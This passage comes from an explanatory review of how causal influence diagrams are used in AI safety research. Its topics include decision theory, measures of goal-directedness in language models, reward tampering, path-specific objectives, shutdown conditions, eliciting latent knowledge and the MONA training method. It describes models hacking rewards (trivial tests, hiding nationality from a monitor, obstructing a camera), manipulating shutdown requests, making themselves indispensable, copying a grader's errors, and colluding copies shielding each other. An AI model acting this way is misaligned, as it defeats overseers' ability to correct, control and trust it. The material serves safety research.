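| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Functional decision theory requires an agent to know what would happen if a piece of code gave a different output everywhere. An agent can learn the effects of physical actions from experiments, but nobody has worked out how to discover the effects of changing a code's output. MacDermott and colleagues note that doing so would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

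The verdict in Newcomb's problem also depends on how the predictor works. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) treats the agent's decision theory as a variable that can affect the prediction, and finds that the size of this effect is crucial for comparing the theories. Adopting a different theory would not change the contents of the box if the predictor used only the agent's age, sex and education, but it could if the predictor also used eye movements or brain activity, which the agent's way of deciding might affect.

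### Which incentive results need the causal reading

In an ordinary influence diagram with one decision, causal and evidential decision theory always recommend the same choice. This is because any path that carries information backwards from the decision goes through something the agent observed, and knowing that observation blocks the path. The clinic's doctor would choose the same treatments under either theory. Everitt and colleagues' four incentive tests therefore apply to agents that follow either theory, as long as nothing else in the environment responds to the agent's policy.

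The two theories lead to different choices when a mechanism does respond to the policy, as the predictor's does. No directed path leads from the decision to the prediction, so the test rules out an instrumental control incentive on the prediction. This is correct for a causal agent. But an evidential or functional agent gives up $1,000 because of what its choice implies about the prediction, so it acts much as if it were controlling the prediction. For these agents, a variable can influence behaviour in this way even when the test rules out an incentive to control it.

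The value of information changes too. In an ordinary diagram, an extra observation cannot make an agent worse off, because the agent can ignore it. But an evidential agent expects $990,000 when the second box is closed and only $11,000 when it is transparent, so it would pay to avoid seeing inside.

Richens and Everitt's theorems also assume that no chance variable responds to the agent's policy. This is reasonable for a doctor but less so for AI systems, since others can copy or inspect their code. MacDermott and colleagues point out that some safety proposals rely on AI systems to report each other's misconduct. Two copies of a system that reasoned like the cooperating twins might protect each other instead.

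### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score instead. They object that the procedure depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms, even though the same causal model can be drawn with or without such labels. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

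To calculate MEG for a given utility function, the researchers first consider every level of expected utility that a policy could achieve. For each level, they find the most random policy that achieves it. From these they choose the policy π′ that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and compare its predictions with random guesses:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E^π[log π′(D | pa_D) − log(1/n)]

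where n is the number of possible decisions and the logarithms are natural. Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best of the candidate policies also does so 80% of the time, and its average log score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Under this definition, so would one that always ran away from it.

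MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. For optimal agents, the score fell from 37.8 when the goal covered one square to 16.8 when it covered three, and was 18.9 for four. Success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, because more policies would succeed. When the researchers instead searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agents always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal explained their behaviour better than the full goal did.

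MEG measures only what a system does in the environment where researchers observe it. If we treated the size of the rock in the pipe as a decision, the rock could get the highest possible score. Kenton and colleagues' definition avoids this because it depends on what would happen if the pipe were different. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG after interventions might also help, but leave this to future work. The score also depends on the choice of variables, since every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions.

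### Goal-directedness in language models

An agent can do badly because it lacks ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

so a score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

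In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. To find out how well a model could do, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated which blocks it would choose if its estimates in the larger task were equally accurate. Two random blocks have an average total height of 15 cm. If a model could reach 17.5 cm with its measuring ability but actually reaches 16.5 cm, it achieves 1.5 cm of a possible 2.5 cm improvement over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.6.

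The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and each number of blocks from three to five. Most were not fully goal-directed. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short of its full abilities.

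The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and all eight models are far behind current ones, so the distinction is now more useful than the ranking. The measure also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones, and it covers only the goal in the prompt, whereas a model might be pursuing a goal it had learned, such as keeping its answers short. For Richens and Everitt's approach, the results suggest that high regret may show that an agent doesn't know how its environment works, or only that it isn't using what it knows. In the second case, an observer who inferred a model of the environment from the agent's decisions could underestimate the agent's knowledge.

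Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It chose optimal moves less often in larger mazes and in those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. Using probes on the model's activations, the researchers recovered a rough map of the maze with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some of its mistakes may have come from errors in the map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

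Another of their experiments resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for what an agent values only as a means. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. The model had mostly, but not completely, adapted to the key being useless.

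## How well do causal influence diagrams guide the design of AI systems?

A designer can use an influence diagram to look for a path from a system's decision to its utility that passes through something the system should leave alone. If there is such a path, the designer can try to remove it by changing the objective. Many safety applications of the method work this way, but removing a path doesn't always make a system safe.

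### Reward tampering

In reinforcement learning, a program computes the agent's reward, and a capable agent might interfere with that program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every room that its camera shows to be clean. It could rewrite the program to award more points, or hang a picture of a clean room in front of the camera. In the causal influence diagram, one path from the robot's actions to its reward goes through the program, and another goes through the camera image. The paper describes design principles that together stop both kinds of tampering from being instrumental goals.

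One of their methods, *current-RF optimisation*, has the agent judge every predicted future by its current reward function, so later changes to that function don't affect its objective. Suppose the robot can either clean ten rooms for one point each or change the program so that it awards 1,000 points for nothing. A robot that maximises the points it will receive changes the program. If the robot scores both plans with the current program, cleaning is worth 10 and changing the program is worth 0, so it cleans.

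*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) points out that this analysis assumes the reward program has no direct effect on the rest of the environment. If changing the program also made the robot's motors run faster, the robot could clean more rooms, so it would again have a reason to change the program.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues treat reward tampering as one case of a wider problem. They call part of an environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. People's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical for designers to rank them. Designers can train the agent to ignore any benefit it would get by changing these beliefs, instead of rewarding the right ones.

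Let Z be the delicate variable, a an action the agent is considering, ā a default action and π the policy it expects to follow later. The *path-specific objective* is, apart from a constant,

U_{π, Z_ā, a}

This objective is the utility that would result if the agent chose a and then followed π, but Z developed as it would have after ā. The diagram for this objective has no path from the action to Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

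In a small test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person would stay put, so pushing doesn't increase its estimated reward, and it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to where the person actually is.

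Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine this objective because it combines the effects of two different actions, so designers have to estimate how Z would have developed. They can simulate a default policy they trust, use a simple rule for how Z normally changes, or keep Z at its current value. Each of these removes the incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action.

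Farquhar and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated recommender systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who clicked became more active. Every ten steps, the training process replaced the worst systems with copies of the best. This favoured systems that made users more predictable. The researchers changed the selection scores to ignore the systems' effects on users' preferences. Across 100 runs, preferences changed more slowly, the recommendations were about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer.

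But preferences still changed, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning side effects are unlikely to do harm. The researchers say that stability is hard to prove and that earlier proposals of this kind implicitly relied on it.

### Shutting a system down

In work with Tom Everitt, Carey uses influence diagrams to study when people can rely on being able to switch a system off. A *shutdown game* contains the path

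D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

where D₁ is the system's earlier behaviour, H is a person's request, D₂ is the system's response, S is whether it has really shut down, and U is the person's utility. The diagram separates D₂ from S because a system could obey the request after creating another system that carries on its work.

The main example is a chatbot trained to keep conversations going. Continuing has a utility of 1 for half of its users and −1 for the other half, and stopping has a utility of 0. Without interference, users ask for whichever is better for them, so a chatbot that doesn't interfere and obeys them gives them an average utility of 0.5. If it manipulates them into asking for the opposite and then obeys, the average is −0.5.

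Carey proves that a person's expected utility is at least zero if three conditions hold:

- **Obedience:** the system always shuts down fully if the person asks it to.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping.
- **Caution:** the expected utility of shutting the system down is at least zero, which represents a neutral outcome.

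Whenever stopping is better, a vigilant person asks the system to stop, and an obedient system does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. On average, the person therefore does at least as well as if the system always stopped. Caution means that the average if the system always stopped is at least zero, so the person's actual average is too.

Without caution, a system could make itself indispensable. Suppose a chatbot takes over a user's medication schedule and manages it badly, but shutting it off suddenly would do even more harm. A vigilant user would keep the chatbot running and still be worse off than if it had never taken over.

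A chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask also gives them an average utility of 0.5. The users get what they want, but they are not in control. If they came to value being obeyed above all else, this chatbot would fail them every time. Carey proves that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a guarantee that users do at least as well as if the system had shut down, even if their values and behaviour change, provided that they remain vigilant.

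Removing the system's incentive to influence the request isn't enough to meet these conditions. With *utility indifference*, the system receives compensation for shutting down, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking a request. But it also has no reason to keep the off switch working. With *causal indifference*, the system prepares for both possible requests but ignores its own influence on which one it receives. This gives it a reason to stay able to shut down, but not to keep the person informed enough to be vigilant.

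Carey's algorithm imposes the three conditions as constraints, so it satisfies them whenever any policy can. But two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, depend on the person's true utility function. If designers knew that function, they could have the system maximise it, and instructions would be much less useful.

Researchers have also used causal models to define intention, deception and harm.

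### Training a system to report what it knows

A system may know things that its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses influence diagrams to study whether training can make such a system honest. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the system's model. The two are the same for a capable enough system with enough information.

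Suppose developers train a system to report whether computer programs are correct, and an engineer grades its answers. The diagram has an arrow from the engineer's evaluation to the system's utility. If the engineer can't always tell whether a program is correct, there is no direct arrow from the program's correctness to the evaluation. The system could therefore learn to report what the engineer would believe instead of its own belief.

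If the engineer makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that is optimal for this training objective copies them. For example, if the engineer predictably misjudges 2% of programs, a system that copies the engineer's judgments scores 100%, while one that always answers correctly scores 98%.

The main theorem concerns an engineer who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, such as on programs with deliberately hidden flaws. An honest system and one that copies the engineer's judgement then both get perfect scores in training, so a training method that does not distinguish between optimal systems may produce either.

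The theorem doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training methods may favour one kind of system over another, and developers could look inside a system as well as at its answers. The theorem also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and the problem would probably be harder without that assumption.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

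Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that answers questions about the world without trying to influence it. They use structural causal models instead of influence diagrams, but their main design rule also removes a causal path, so that training never rewards or selects a system for what happens after people see its predictions. Training instead compares the predictions with a target based on fixed data and prior assumptions. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, and a separate safeguard uses these forecasts to withhold any answer that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

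A predictor could still be dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as dangerous if using it with the safeguard raises the log-odds of the harm above a set limit, compared with giving no answers at all. They group predictors by how well they do on the training objective and prove that, at any point in training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C limits how much training can multiply that share within a group. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

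The proof is that if the dangerous share of every group is at most C × R, so is the overall share. The safety argument therefore depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, in which the predictor repeatedly judged dangerous answers to be safe. They expect C to be small because nothing in training directly favours such errors. These reasons are plausible, but they don't provide a value of C or R for a real system.

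The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor. It measures danger using probabilities supported by the data and prior assumptions, so it could miss a hazard that the data don't reveal.

### Do trained agents behave as the diagrams predict?

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training method intended to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent uses one action to set up an undeserved reward for a later one. They used an influence diagram to analyse which incentives the method removes, and they compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning.

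An ordinary agent maximises the sum of its present and future rewards, so paths lead from each action through later states to the agent's utility. The new method trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer approves of in advance. Later states and rewards no longer affect the objective for the current action, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them.

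In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward if the tests were correct, even if they covered little of the task. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made the code trivial. Its measured reward was high, but it did poorly on better tests the researchers had withheld. The new method lowered its measured reward but improved its results on the withheld tests.

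The researchers found the same contrast in two other environments. In one, a model learned to hide an applicant's nationality in a rewritten loan application so that it could use the nationality later without a monitor noticing. In the other, a simulated agent was supposed to score with one block, but it learned to obstruct a camera and then score twice.

The diagram also helps explain when the method fails. If the overseer waits to see the results of an action before approving it, the action can again affect its own evaluation through later states. The researchers found that multi-step reward hacking could return in this case.

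These results support the prediction that removing a path can remove the behaviour it encourages. But the researchers designed the environments to include a hack that increases the agent's reward, so the experiments don't show how often a path in a diagram leads to bad behaviour in ordinary systems. The two experiments with language models used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is far less capable than current models.

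With this method, an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. The agent may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, which is one reason Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time.

### Where the method falls short

In his 2024 thesis, Carey says that causal models of incentives have succeeded in describing safety problems precisely and showing how they are related. For example, path-specific objectives brought together earlier work on reward tampering and user manipulation. He considers the models only partly successful for designing real systems, because only a handful of researchers had tried to apply them in practical experiments.

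Designers need to know the causal graph to use the method. Carey thinks it works best when they know which variables affect each other but not by how much. Designers often know this about the training objective, since they chose it themselves, but less often about its effects on people. If they leave out an arrow, they may wrongly conclude that an incentive is absent. With enough experimental data, they may be able to measure a property such as fairness directly, without the graph.

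The diagram also doesn't show whether changing users' opinions could gain a recommender one extra click in a million or double its clicks. No one had established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one. Measuring the strength of an instrumental control incentive is difficult because its definition uses a nested counterfactual, which nobody can observe.

A single fixed graph may also describe a changing situation poorly. Suppose a robot can reach its off switch only after entering a control room. The diagram must include an arrow from the robot's later actions to the switch, even for cases where the robot is locked outside. The test then can't distinguish the safe cases from the dangerous ones. Carey suggests developing similar tests for probability trees and game trees, in which each sequence of events has its own branch.

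Finally, a trained system may not follow the best policy for the objective in the diagram. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers give a model a particular character, it might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage. Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to imitate human text may learn human drives such as self-preservation. A diagram of a later training objective would not show either of these causes. Carey's shutdown conditions avoid this problem because they describe what the system does, whether or not it maximises anything. Developers still have to find out whether the system meets them.

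Carey recommends starting from a safety problem, such as keeping a system under human control, and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for uses for them.

### Could a robust agent supply the causal model?

To apply a path-specific objective to a recommender system, designers need to know how the system predicts it will change users' preferences or how those preferences would develop without it. Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests that a robust agent may already have learned some of this information. If adapting well requires a causal model, designers might be able to use the agent's model to shape its incentives instead of building their own.

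Carey raises several objections to this argument. Real systems don't adapt well to every possible change, so they may not have the whole model. The part they do have may be spread over millions of weights, where it is hard to find or change. A system redesigned with this information might also perform worse than the original. And the theorem provides only a model of interventions, while the definitions of several incentives require counterfactuals.

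Developers could try to recover the model from the agent's decisions, as in the theorem's proof. They would need to know the relevant variables, the agent's utility function and any direct effects of its decisions on the environment. They would also need reliable decisions from the agent for a very large number of hypothetical shifts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that an agent may have learned a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. If so, they could infer a false model from its decisions.

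Asking the system would be simpler, but training it on human evaluations might teach it to give the answers people expect. The impossibility theorem covers only questions about the values of variables, but questions about causes could be just as hard for people to check.

The remaining option is to look inside the system. Carey suggests building on studies of networks that play chess and Othello to test whether advanced systems contain causal models, and finding the model that a system uses in its decisions. For a recommender, developers would have to identify what represents users' preferences and check that changing that representation alters the recommendations as expected. They would also have to use the system's knowledge to predict how preferences would develop under a default policy. This prediction requires only a model of interventions, so a designer could estimate a path-specific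 objective without knowing the answer to every counterfactual question.
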